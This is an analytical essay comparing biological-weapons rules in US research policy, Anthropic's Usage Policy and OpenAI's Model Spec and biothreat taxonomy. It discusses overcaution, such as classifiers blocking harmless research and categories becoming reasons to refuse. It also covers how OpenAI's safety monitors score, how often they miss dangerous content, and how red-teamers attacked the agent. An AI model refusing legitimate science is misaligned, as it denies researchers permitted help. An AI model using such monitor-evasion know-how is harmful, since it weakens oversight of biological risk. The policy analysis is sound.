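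The seven outcomes are almost the same as in 2012, but the government now uses them to decide which research to prohibit as well as which to review. It also dropped the list of agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of biological societies, describes this as a move to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. The definition of a biological agent now comes from the federal criminal code, with toxins added. It is broad enough to include bread mould, so the ban relies on the requirement of serious consequences to exclude harmless work.

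The new system is still incomplete in October 2026. Agencies have 180 days, until January 2027, to write their guidance. The order suspends federally funded research that might fall under the ban until the guidance and the review arrangements are in place.

### The same traits in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic forbids users from modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" certain traits. Anthropic cites no source for the list of traits, but it matches the research rules much more closely than the treaties.

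| Trait or outcome | Fink report, 2004 | US research policies, 2012 and 2026 | Anthropic's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm | Virulence | Harmful consequences | Lethality, virulence |
| Easier spread | Transmissibility | Transmissibility, ability to disseminate | Transmissibility |
| Longer survival outside a host | Under weaponization | Stability | Environmental persistence |
| Defeating vaccines or drugs | Yes | Yes | Resistance to medical countermeasures |
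| Escaping detection | Yes | Yes | Resistance to detection |
| Infecting different species | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Making the host more susceptible | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Recreating an extinct agent | No category of its own | Yes | Not named |

Some of the missing items may make little practical difference. For example, recreating an extinct virus as a weapon would break Anthropic's separate ban on synthesizing or producing biological weapons. Changing which species an agent infects is a more noticeable omission, because a change that lets an animal virus infect people could start a pandemic. Anthropic could probably treat that as a change in transmissibility, but the US government lists the two separately.

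The verbs also differ. The government mostly uses words such as "enhancing" and "increasing" to describe changes that add danger. Anthropic's "adjust" covers any change, so read literally it would include weakening a virus to make a vaccine. The clause appears under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", which suggests that Anthropic doesn't intend to include vaccine work.

Anthropic is stricter than the government about work done entirely on a computer. The 2026 federal policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when researchers use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to create the agent. Anthropic bans "design", which makes sense because its product can help with that step and the company usually has no control over the laboratory.

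### Why enhancement differs from the other stages

A ban on delivery hinders science relatively little. Emergency planners need to understand how an agent might spread after an attack, but no vaccine or treatment depends on instructions for releasing a pathogen against people. A ban on enhancement interferes more, because the prohibited outcome is often what honest researchers are studying. For instance, to find out whether a new antiviral will keep working, researchers have to know how a virus might become resistant to it.

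American regulators had to allow for medical and basic research. Texas Tech University's guidance on the 2024 policy gives examples of work that would typically fall outside Category 2, including basic studies of how viruses behave and tests of antivirals against circulating human viruses, provided that nobody reasonably expects a resistant strain to become an enhanced pandemic threat. Under a footnote in the 2026 policy, officials are to weigh the potential contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. A rule on delivery would need far fewer such qualifications.

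Enhancement, like acquisition and production, is part of everyday laboratory work, but it is harder to explain without giving instructions. For acquisition and production, the explanation and the instructions are usually easy to separate, as they are for botulinum toxin. But knowing which change would make a virus spread more easily is already part of a design for such a virus. This is why the H5N1 board found it so hard to publish the valuable part of the research and withhold the dangerous part.

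Enhancement, unlike a biological attack, can also happen by accident. A researcher may find that an altered virus has become more dangerous than she expected. Good intentions are therefore much less reassuring for enhancement than for delivery, where the main concern is that someone wants to hurt people. The 2026 policy requires scientists whose work may have exceeded its threshold to stop immediately and notify the authorities within 24 hours.

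This argument has limits. Knowing about a change doesn't give a person the skill or the laboratory to make it. Many questions about enhanced traits also don't involve designing anything. Someone who asks why last winter's flu vaccine worked poorly is asking about a virus that escapes immunisation, and any doctor could answer. A model can also explain in general terms how flu viruses adapt to new hosts without proposing changes to a particular strain. So a ban on enhancement doesn't have to prohibit the whole subject. But because "enhancement" covers both the doctor's explanation and an attacker's plan, the developer has to distinguish them by how specific the answer is.

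The Fink committee could use broad categories because a group of scientists would look at each case and weigh its benefits. A chatbot applying the same list under a content policy usually has no such group to consult, so a category meant to start a discussion can become a reason to refuse. In 2026 Anthropic blocked research accounts over possible gain-of-function work.

### Too broad or too narrow

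Scientists who worry about excessive restriction can cite the Fink report itself. Its committee opposed creating a class of "sensitive but unclassified" information in biology because it thought "inevitably general and vague categories" would discourage valuable defensive research, which it considered a greater danger than the occasional publication of something harmful. The committee was writing in 2004 about government secrecy, but its reasoning also applies to a chatbot's rules, because a scientist who can't tell where the boundary is may avoid asking legitimate questions. The committee also warned that American limits would offer little protection if other countries didn't adopt them. Participants in the WHO meeting likewise wanted research on how H5N1 spreads and causes disease to continue, although they supported keeping the temporary pause on the most dangerous experiments until safety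 conditions were settled.

Other researchers say the rules cover too little. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* identified "substantial gaps" in the American policies of 2012 and 2017. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, objected that the 2024 policy, like earlier ones, applied only to government-funded research. He also found that it had dropped an important principle from its predecessors. That principle had kept scientists from building a pandemic pathogen that was unlikely ever to cause a pandemic unless they built it.

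The 2026 policy answers only some of these complaints. It bans federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which goes further than restoring the principle that Epstein missed. But it mostly doesn't restrict such research when the money is private. Institutions that receive federal funds must report privately funded work of this kind, while other institutions are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all of this work. Scientists who feared vague categories now face a funding ban that applies to any biological agent and depends on a prediction about "significant negative societal consequences".

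That prediction at least gives reviewers a reason to let minor cases through. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar threshold for AI. They argue that decades of experience with dual-use research should guide AI testing, and that testers should concentrate on capabilities that could lead to pandemics or other widespread harm, whatever the user intends. They consider "bioweapons planning" too ambiguous and too narrow a target for testing.

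Anthropic's clause on modifying agents has no severity threshold. Read literally, it covers a company making its bacterial pesticide last longer on leaves, because that adjusts the environmental persistence of a biological agent. The heading about weapons suggests that this use is allowed, but a classifier trained to recognise the listed traits could still block it.

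## OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threat content

OpenAI has published two sets of rules that cover biological weapons. The *Model Spec* sets out in general terms how OpenAI's models should answer. A more specific taxonomy from July 2025 sorts biological content into three classes, which OpenAI uses to train its models and check their answers. Both refer to stages of weapons development, but under the taxonomy the stage alone never determines whether a user gets an answer.

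### The Model Spec rule from 2024 to 2026

The first draft of the *Model Spec*, from May 2024, named only one activity, barring OpenAI's models from providing instructions "related to creating" CBRN threats. By default, the models were to share other information if it had reasonable uses besides a CBRN threat or was generally easy to find online. OpenAI didn't explain what the models should do when instructions for creating a weapon were easy to find.

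The draft covered self-harm and catastrophic harm under the same rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the draft, recommended separate rules, arguing that models need to follow the one on catastrophic harm more precisely and that people will try harder to get around it. OpenAI later wrote a separate rule for self-harm.

A February 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec put more weight on open discussion. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says people should be able to explore and debate any topic, however controversial, but still rules out detailed instructions for building a bomb.

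By 27 October 2025, OpenAI's weapons rule barred "any steps related to creating, obtaining, magnifying, or deploying" CBRN weapons. This rule is part of a wider ban on detailed help with harmful activities, which allows only neutral facts in answers to dual-use questions.

The three new verbs extended the rule beyond making a weapon to obtaining, multiplying and using one. OpenAI also dropped the allowance for information that is easy to find online, which had been its closest equivalent to the public-domain exemption in export control. It makes no exception for informational or historical questions either, so a historian of the Soviet weapons programme can get the facts but not the method.

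It is unclear how general an answer has to be before it stops counting as a "step". The wider ban covers detailed steps, while the clause on CBRN weapons covers "any" steps. In OpenAI's example, a user with a tiny sample of a pathogen reveals a wish to infect someone. The forbidden reply offers only "the general steps involved", which suggests that OpenAI means "any" literally. But OpenAI comments that a hard refusal suits malicious intent, so the example doesn't settle how to answer a user without that intent.

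Two examples under a neighbouring rule show how much stated intent can matter. The model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if a user simply asks for it, but refuse if the user wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosives. OpenAI's reason for the refusal is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. Uplift can't be the reason, because the formula is in school textbooks.

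OpenAI has also narrowed an exception for text that users supply themselves. Under the 2024 draft, models were never to refuse to translate, summarise or analyse such text, whatever the other rules. Under the 2025 version, a model may still rework the user's own material, on the reasoning that someone who already has a text gains little from a translation. The model may not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details or correct instructions meant to cause harm, and OpenAI may block such requests by other means. This distinction closely matches uplift, since correcting a flawed protocol gives the user help they didn't already have.

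On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is minimising harm, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported. The changes described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) concern context, human oversight, side effects and style, not weapons. thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the "red line" principles unchanged, including the one that nobody should ever use OpenAI's models to help create biological or nuclear weapons. The four verbs are therefore probably still there, although OpenAI also made many small edits.

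thezvi complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. The older weapons examples have the same weakness. One user asks whether the government regulates the Ebola virus, and another all but announces an attack. Most of the hard questions come from people between these two, such as the vaccine researcher whose virus keeps dying in culture. OpenAI wrote its taxonomy for that middle ground.

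### Three classes of biological content

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks online for a user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described the decision as precautionary. The decision required stronger safeguards, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the product's risks and protections, sets out the taxonomy behind them.

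| Class | What it covers | Answer to the public | Answer to vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weaponization | Help associated with real bioweapons work and unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refusal | Refusal |
| High Risk Dual Use Biology | Help that meaningfully enables work on a self-replicating agent | General information without actionable detail | Detailed help |
| Low Risk Dual Use Biology | Scientific explanations and overviews that don't directly enable research or the purchase of materials | Explanation | Explanation |

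OpenAI's Biological Weaponization class includes activities from opposite ends of a weapons programme, despite being named after a single stage. OpenAI gives two examples: evading DNA synthesis screening and optimising an attack. Companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous sequences, so evading the screening is a way of acquiring an agent. Optimising an attack belongs to planning or delivery. The two are in the same class because people with honest purposes almost never need help with either. Security researchers who test screening systems for weaknesses are an exception, but OpenAI's rule requires refusing them too.

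High Risk Dual Use Biology alone covers nearly every stage of weapons development. OpenAI defines it as help with the "design, modification, propagation, stabilization, or operational deployment of a self-replicating biological agent". Those five terms correspond roughly to planning, enhancement, production, weaponization and delivery. Even deployment can be peaceful, as when wildlife agencies scatter baits containing live rabies vaccine for foxes.

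Read literally, the definition has two gaps. Acquisition isn't among its five terms, but OpenAI presumably considers help with acquiring materials for high-risk research to be high-risk, because it excludes such help from Low Risk Dual Use Biology. The omission of toxins is more awkward. Toxins don't replicate themselves, so growing the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin would fit the definition, but purifying a poison from a plant would not. OpenAI still treats toxins as dangerous, since the *Model Spec* forbids steps towards a toxin weapon and one of the company's own safety tests used a plant toxin.

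The three classes can divide a single stage, such as production. An explanation of how viruses multiply inside cells is Low Risk Dual Use Biology. A working protocol for growing a particular dangerous virus is High Risk Dual Use Biology, because a vaccine laboratory might need it. A plan for growing enough of the virus to attack a city is Biological Weaponization. All three are within the taxonomy's scope because they concern production. The attack plan is in a different class from the protocol because it is less likely to have a legitimate use, and the protocol is in a different class from the explanation because it is more detailed.

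OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A user who asks for a high-risk protocol may therefore get a low-risk overview instead of a refusal. In a June 2025 post, OpenAI described the aim as giving "high-level insights that support expert understanding" while leaving out enough detail to prevent misuse by novices. Experts can fill in some of the missing detail from training and experience. But a vaccine researcher who already understands her virus in general terms won't learn from an overview why it keeps dying.

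### The weaponization lifecycle

OpenAI used stages when it worked out where attackers might want a model's help. Its threat model has two main pathways. In the first, a model helps novices acquire or create a known biological threat and release it. In the second, it helps experts create, modify and release one.

OpenAI then worked with outside experts to build a "weaponization lifecycle", a detailed map of how different attackers might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. The map links dozens of tactics and techniques to the phases of such a project and marks where an attacker would turn to a model for knowledge, troubleshooting or tasks that an agent can carry out online.

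Some of those points are "critical steps". A step is critical if failing at it would badly delay an attacker or make them give up, if it is common to several kinds of attacker, such as states, terrorist groups and lone individuals, and if AI could play a central part in completing it. Semi-critical steps are also common, and AI could help with them, but some attackers could do without them.

The list can change even when the biology doesn't, because of the condition about AI. A step that no model could help with in 2025 may become critical once models improve. OpenAI has committed to revisiting its assumptions as technology and world politics change.

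A critical step in an attack can also be routine in vaccine work, and help with it would then fall under High Risk Dual Use Biology rather than Biological Weaponization. OpenAI uses the lifecycle to identify where its safeguards have to be strong, and the taxonomy to determine what content a given user can receive.

OpenAI also concluded from the lifecycle that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. That gives the company a second chance to stop someone whose individual questions look harmless. It scans conversations, sends suspicious accounts to human reviewers and bans people who try to create a biological threat. OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from the testers it had hired to attack the agent. Every active tester ended up in the high-risk queue, and reviewers banned their accounts. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because testers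 trying to break a system in a hurry are much more conspicuous than a patient attacker.

### How well the monitor sorts answers

OpenAI supplements the model's training with two automated monitors, which check users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first detects whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the answer to a class of the taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it.

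OpenAI reported each monitor's recall, the share of relevant items it catches, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. The fast classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 on content resembling ordinary traffic. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647, but on a deliberately hard set. That set included both attacks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use, and biology experts labelled each item by hand.

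If the hard set contained 100 items that the reasoning monitor should have caught, the monitor would have caught about 84 and missed about 16. At a precision of 0.647, it would also have raised about 46 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in three would have been a mistake. OpenAI chose to prioritize catching dangerous content and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

These figures don't give the error rate in everyday use. Most biology questions are much easier to classify than borderline cases, which should reduce false positives. But dangerous requests are also much rarer, which lowers precision. Suppose, for illustration, that one biology conversation in 1,000 deserves blocking and that the monitor wrongly blocks only 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 conversations, it would block 999 harmless ones and 84 of the 100 dangerous ones. More than nine in ten blocked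 conversations would be harmless.

The share of dangerous requests that succeed should be lower than the 16 per cent that the monitor missed, because the model itself refuses most of them or answers in safe, general terms. Without the monitors, the agent answered safely 87.9 per cent of the time when given hard prompts written by testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. If the monitor caught 84 per cent of the rest, unsafe answers to about 2 in 100 prompts would still get through. This estimate is rough because OpenAI measured the two rates on different prompts, and a prompt that gets an unsafe answer from the model may well get past the monitor too.

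OpenAI scored the monitor on how well it separated high-risk and weaponization content, as one group, from all other biology content. That is enough for the public product, where the monitor should block both. Under trusted access, however, the system has to give detailed help with high-risk work while still blocking weaponization. The published figures don't show how well it can tell these two apart.

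Human experts also disagree about the borderline cases. Sixteen testers made 179 submissions to OpenAI, and 16 of these scored above the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that the content was allowed. The testers also flagged 25 cases in which the agent seemed too cautious about safe biology. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy can conflict with expert opinion, especially on dual-use technologies, and that some high-risk content may get through as a result, though it considers refusing harmless questions the more likely error.

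### Trusted access and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI plans to help the vaccine researcher through trusted access. In June 2025, the company announced that it was developing a way to give vetted institutions more helpful models. According to the system card published a month later, approved customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the system would still block weaponization content.

The programme now has its own model line, GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI launched on 16 April 2026 with Amgen and Moderna among its customers. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use it since 11 September. OpenAI released the newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public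 model. OpenAI did no further training and changed only which requests the model answers and who can use it.

GPT-Rosalind-6 handles dual-use questions along the same division as the 2025 taxonomy. It refuses fewer of them than Astra but should still refuse to help make a biological weapon. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, which OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, had refused only 1.8 per cent, so trusted access hasn't become steadily more permissive. OpenAI may have tightened the rules for vetted users, or the newer model may be more cautious.

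OpenAI also used the same test to estimate how much knowledge safety training might be hiding. Each model made 32 attempts at every question, and OpenAI took the most frequent answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3 per cent right, and Astra got 63.3 per cent. When OpenAI counted every refusal by GPT-Rosalind-6 as a correct answer, the model's score rose to 85.0 per cent, above the 80 per cent that the company treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI therefore classes GPT-Rosalind-6 as High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical.

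An organisation must show a legitimate life-sciences mission, a credible use and proper access controls. Companies and other non-government applicants also go through business verification and compliance checks. Government bodies have a separate route, limited to approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them to inform an experiment, a publication or an important decision.

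Under these conditions, OpenAI can rely on evidence about an institution instead of guessing a stranger's purpose. The conditions also shift part of the risk to the customer, since a careless laboratory could let the wrong person use its account. OpenAI considers this risk minimal because of its vetting. The conditions do little for a retired microbiologist or a teacher at a small school, who has a good reason to ask but no institution to apply through. They depend on what the public model will explain.

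### Whether a model should explain how things work

OpenAI leaves general explanations open to everyone and accepts that some people who are planning harm will read them. The usual defence is that explanations add little to what textbooks provide, benefit many people, don't replace laboratory skill, and go mostly to people whose purpose nobody can determine from a message. Critics can answer that a user can then ask a capable model what to do with the explanation, and the model can help turn it into a plan.

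OpenAI's best evidence on uplift comes from a test in which people without a background in biosafety played novice attackers. They took two one-hour quizzes about creating abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax, using search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. The agent's safeguards were on, which presumably still let participants get as much general science from it as they liked. The average abrin score was 44.7 per cent without the agent and 50.5 per cent with it, while the average anthrax score was 37.8 per cent without it and 36.9 per cent with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect and found no sign of one, but the data are also consistent with a modest benefit on the abrin questions.

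Two virologists from the biosecurity group SecureBio got a more worrying result from a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. They could "stack" tasks, getting background knowledge, an experimental design, protocols and practical help in one interaction, which they thought gave a clearer path to harm than earlier models had. This supports the critics' point about plans, but the model they tested supplied the protocols as well as the science. If the public model reliably stops after the background knowledge, users would not get the design, protocols or practical help from it.

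A user might still collect harmless-looking answers over many sessions and combine them into something dangerous. OpenAI rates this risk as low, citing the novice quizzes. An hour-long quiz is poor evidence for that rating, because the attackers in OpenAI's own threat model work for weeks or months. Scanning whole accounts addresses the danger more directly, as long as OpenAI can link the accounts a user works from.

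The argument from wide benefit conflicts slightly with the argument from textbooks. If an attacker gains little because the science is already in print, then a student gains little for the same reason. A fairly good reply is that understanding is often all that a student, patient or journalist wants, whereas an attacker needs much more. There are also vastly more students than attackers. And it would be hard to withhold mechanism-level science without losing most of biology, because OpenAI would have to block nearly everything that its fast classifier recognises as biology, including questions about how vaccines work.

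The argument from practical skill had solid support in 2025. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that didn't refuse. They concluded that an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills and judgement, partly because the agent made mistakes that could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for someone with some experience. They expected the greatest uplift among graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience. They also thought the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to persist.

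That argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that the barriers of laboratory access and sensitive materials "are not absolute". GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 61.3 per cent on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0 per cent for the previous version, according to Infobae's account of OpenAI's own tests. If a model can find a novice's mistakes, lack of experience protects the public less. But this is mainly a reason to withhold troubleshooting, as OpenAI does, because an explanation of how a toxin works won't help a novice fix a failed experiment.

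The argument does not apply to people who already have the skills. OpenAI's threat model includes such experts, who may lack only an idea. In 2025, specialists from Signature Science, a company with national-security expertise in the life sciences, tested whether a version of an OpenAI model without safeguards could help design new biological threats. It summarised the published literature well but did not significantly help them design anything new, feasible and dangerous. That result is more than a year old, and much stronger models have appeared since.

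Weak evidence of harmful intent is a reason to answer a question, because most people who ask ambiguous questions are honest. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get an answer, although a thief could use the same list. OpenAI called this "the nature of knowledge at times" and left any misuse to be handled under its usage policies. OpenAI still takes much the same approach. It tells its models to assume good intentions when a user's purpose is unclear, and never to ask about that purpose in order to decide whether to refuse.

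An attacker can easily exploit this by not stating a purpose, and a biological attack does far more harm than shoplifting. But the same uncertainty strengthens the case for limiting detail, because OpenAI doesn't have to guess who is asking if the public answer would be of little use to an attacker. Evidence of intent also builds up over time, since a user who returns to the same dangerous subject every day reveals more than one who sends a single message.

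On balance, these arguments justify answering most questions about mechanisms, as long as the model withholds the next step. They are weakest for enhancement, because an explanation of an enhanced trait may already contain much of the design. OpenAI allows general explanations only if they don't "directly empower" someone to do the work, and an explanation of an enhanced trait can fail that condition.

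## Anthropic's Usage Policy: from a general weapons ban to a list of stages

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the rules for using its Claude models, classifies what people do with the models, whereas OpenAI's taxonomy classifies answers and gives general explanations their own class. In June 2024, a single clause of the policy covered every weapon from a rifle to a nuclear bomb. The version in force since 12 November 2026 has six clauses, and many of the added words are verbs for particular stages of weapons development.

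### From one clause to six

An early version of the ban, in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), forbade users to "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons, explosives and other things designed to harm or kill people. By 6 June 2024 Anthropic had changed the verbs to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute", but neither version named CBRN weapons.

Both versions put weapons in the same section as drugs and other illegal or highly regulated goods, which probably explains the verbs of trade. Because of those verbs, the 2024 clause, read literally, barred a licensed gun shop from writing an advertisement with Claude but did not cover obtaining or using a weapon. Anthropic's bans on illegal activity and facilitating violence still applied to a would-be attacker.

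The next version took effect on 15 September 2025. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, preserves its four weapons clauses. Users could not:

- produce, modify, design or illegally acquire weapons, explosives or other systems meant to harm or kill people, including dangerous materials
- design or develop "weaponization and delivery processes" for deploying weapons
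- get around regulations in order to obtain a weapon or its precursors
- make or develop CBRN weapons, high-yield explosives or the precursors of either, including "modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures"

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced this version, discussed cybersecurity, politics, law enforcement and consumer products but not weapons. Journalists found the weapons changes by comparing the texts. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* noted the omission, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude* described the new text as stating more clearly what was forbidden. Anthropic gave only general reasons for the update, citing user feedback, product changes, regulation and its own enforcement priorities, so its specific reason for naming CBRN weapons that year can only be inferred.

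Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in October 2026. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of the latest changes clarify existing rules, and that the company drew on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. According to La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026), people had tried to use the models to create weapons-related instructions and control software. This misuse accounts well for the new wording on control software, working components and armed drones, which Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* listed as the weapons changes. It accounts less well for the longer list of verbs in the CBRN rule or the list of traits that resembles the rules on risky biological research.

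Anthropic's official page gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that the rules applied from that day. The table compares the verbs in a copy from 26 November with those in the two earlier versions.

| Stage | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Design | Design | Design; plan the deployment (CBRN weapons and explosive devices) |
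| Acquisition | No verb | Illegally acquire; circumvent controls to acquire | Illegally acquire; circumvent controls; acquire (CBRN weapons and explosive devices) |
| Production | Produce | Produce; synthesize or otherwise develop (CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives) | Develop, produce; synthesize, produce (CBRN weapons and explosive devices) |
| Enhancement | Modify | Modify; modifications to evade detection or countermeasures | Modify; modify, design or test agents to change any of six traits |
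| Weaponization | No verb | Design or develop weaponization processes | Weaponize (drones, vehicles and other platforms) |
| Delivery | No verb | Design or develop delivery processes | Develop delivery systems; operate, deploy (CBRN weapons and explosive devices) |
| Testing | No verb | No verb | Test |
| Selling and moving | Market, distribute | No verb | Illegally sell or transfer |

Anthropic dropped marketing and distribution from its list of prohibited stages in 2025. It restored selling in 2026, but only where the sale is illegal, so the policy now allows advertisements for a gun shop. The company also widened the CBRN clause from "high-yield" explosives to any explosive device.

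### Reading the verbs closely

Weaponization has nearly disappeared as a named stage. In 2025 the word applied to any weapon, including biological agents. In the current text, "weaponize" means arming drones, vehicles and other platforms. Someone preparing a biological agent for release would still break the rules, because Anthropic bans producing biological weapons and their "delivery mechanisms". The treaties also cover this step through the items they ban, rather than by naming it as a stage.

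The policy has two rules on acquisition. For weapons in general, users may not "illegally acquire, sell, or transfer" them, or get around licensing and export controls. For CBRN weapons and explosive devices, the rule uses "acquire" without "illegally". The qualifier makes sense for most weapons because many countries let people buy hunting rifles under conditions that vary from place to place, and a customer who asks which permit she needs is trying to comply. Private buyers have no comparable lawful market for nerve agents to use as weapons, so adding "illegally" there would mainly invite arguments about which country's law applied. The unqualified rule also covers governments that have nuclear weapons and the contractors who supply them, whose work may be legal.

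Legality matters only for acquiring, selling and transferring weapons. Anthropic bans using Claude to develop, produce, modify, design or test a weapon even when the work is lawful. A shop may therefore use Claude to sell a rifle legally, but a licensed manufacturer may not use it to design one. The manufacturer can still use Claude for its payroll, because the prohibitions "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business".

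Because the policy lists design, a user can break it before any material exists. This was already true in 2023, when "design" was the first verb. In 2026 Anthropic added design and planning a deployment to the CBRN clause itself, so a person with no agent or laboratory violates the clause by using Claude to plan a CBRN attack. The clause doesn't separately list planning to acquire or produce a weapon. Anthropic would presumably treat such planning as using Claude to acquire or produce one, though a strict reader could object that planning to acquire a weapon isn't the same as acquiring it.

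The clause on enhancement now lists more traits and forbids modifications to "biological or chemical agents". In 2025 the forbidden modifications were part of a ban on developing weapons and their precursors, but the new clause doesn't mention weapons. A researcher accused of breaking it can't clear herself just by showing that she had no weapon. She would have to rely on the section's heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons".

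Through every revision, Anthropic has kept its ban on work on "dangerous materials" without defining the term. The clause ends with "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force", and the grammar allows that phrase to limit either everything on the list or only the last item, "other systems". If it limits only the last item, the ban covers a chemist testing a corrosive cleaning fluid. The other reading, which excludes her work, is much more sensible.

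### Science is allowed by silence

The weapons section doesn't mention explaining, discussing or teaching, so Anthropic implicitly permits explanations of scientific mechanisms. A student who asks how a nerve agent stops the muscles working isn't designing, making or acquiring anything, and the policy governs "how our products and services are used", not which subjects people may raise.

The weapons clauses now describe acts, while the 2023 policy was closer to a rule about subjects and texts. The headings in the 2023 policy's main list of prohibited uses ended in the word "content", and one clause forbade providing instructions for creating illegal goods.

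The weapons section of Anthropic's policy has no explicit exemption for research, so it protects scientists less well than it would with one. EU export controls expressly exclude basic scientific research, and American criminal law counts "bona fide research" as a peaceful purpose. Other sections of Anthropic's policy also make exceptions. The cybersecurity section doesn't prohibit security research, testing or tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to work on, and the surveillance section allows for journalism and legal research.

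Another part of the policy implies that Anthropic accepts legitimate work with dangerous substances. It sets conditions for hardware that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval, including equipment that mixes or dispenses hazardous chemical or biological materials. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and a controller independent of the model must enforce the safety limits. Anthropic would have little reason to write these rules if it regarded all such work as weapons development.

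### A block is not a violation

Anthropic tells users that its real-time safeguards may block some outputs, but that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy. The June 2024 text had no such statement.

Whether someone breaks the policy depends on what they are using Claude to do, but the safeguards' decisions are based only on the conversation. Anthropic can set the safeguards to block more than the policy forbids so that fewer dangerous requests get through, which means a harmless question can be blocked. An answer from Claude also doesn't prove that the user is following the policy, since someone building a weapon breaks it even by asking for help renting premises.

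A block denies the user an answer, while a suspected violation can lead to a warning, restricted access, suspension or the loss of the account. Separating the two lets Anthropic run a cautious filter without suspecting every user it blocks of a violation. However, the words "by itself" mean that Anthropic could still count a long run of blocks on one subject as part of the evidence against an account.

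A researcher whose harmless request is blocked can also commit a real violation by trying to get around the block, because Anthropic separately forbids users to bypass its guardrails intentionally without authorisation. Rewording a question to make it clearer presumably doesn't count, but the policy doesn't define the line between clarification and evasion. The approved alternative is to apply for adjusted safeguards, which Anthropic may offer to life scientists and security specialists who meet the criteria of its verification programmes. Approval changes what the software blocks, but the weapons clauses still apply because they belong to the standards for all users.

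### Tailored contracts for governments

Since at least June 2024, Anthropic has reserved the right to sign contracts that tailor its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate. The provision does not rule out changes to the weapons restrictions.

Anthropic has described a narrower practice in *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what Anthropic may allow carefully selected agencies to do, but keeps the prohibition on "the design or use of weapons" for them. The page is older than the current policy, and Anthropic could change its practice without changing the policy's wording.

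In February 2026 the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, designated the company a supply-chain risk after it declined to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The dispute was not about CBRN weapons, but it makes it harder to dismiss the provision on government contracts as a formality, because governments do ask for different terms on weapons.

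### What a list gains and what it risks

The best argument for listing verbs is that people can follow a rule more easily if they know what it covers. In 2024 an engineer writing targeting software could have told himself that software isn't a weapon. He can't use that excuse under the current text, which names targeting. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns product teams that even if most of the changes are clarification, as Anthropic insists, a customer or the team's own lawyers can now cite the explicit wording against them.

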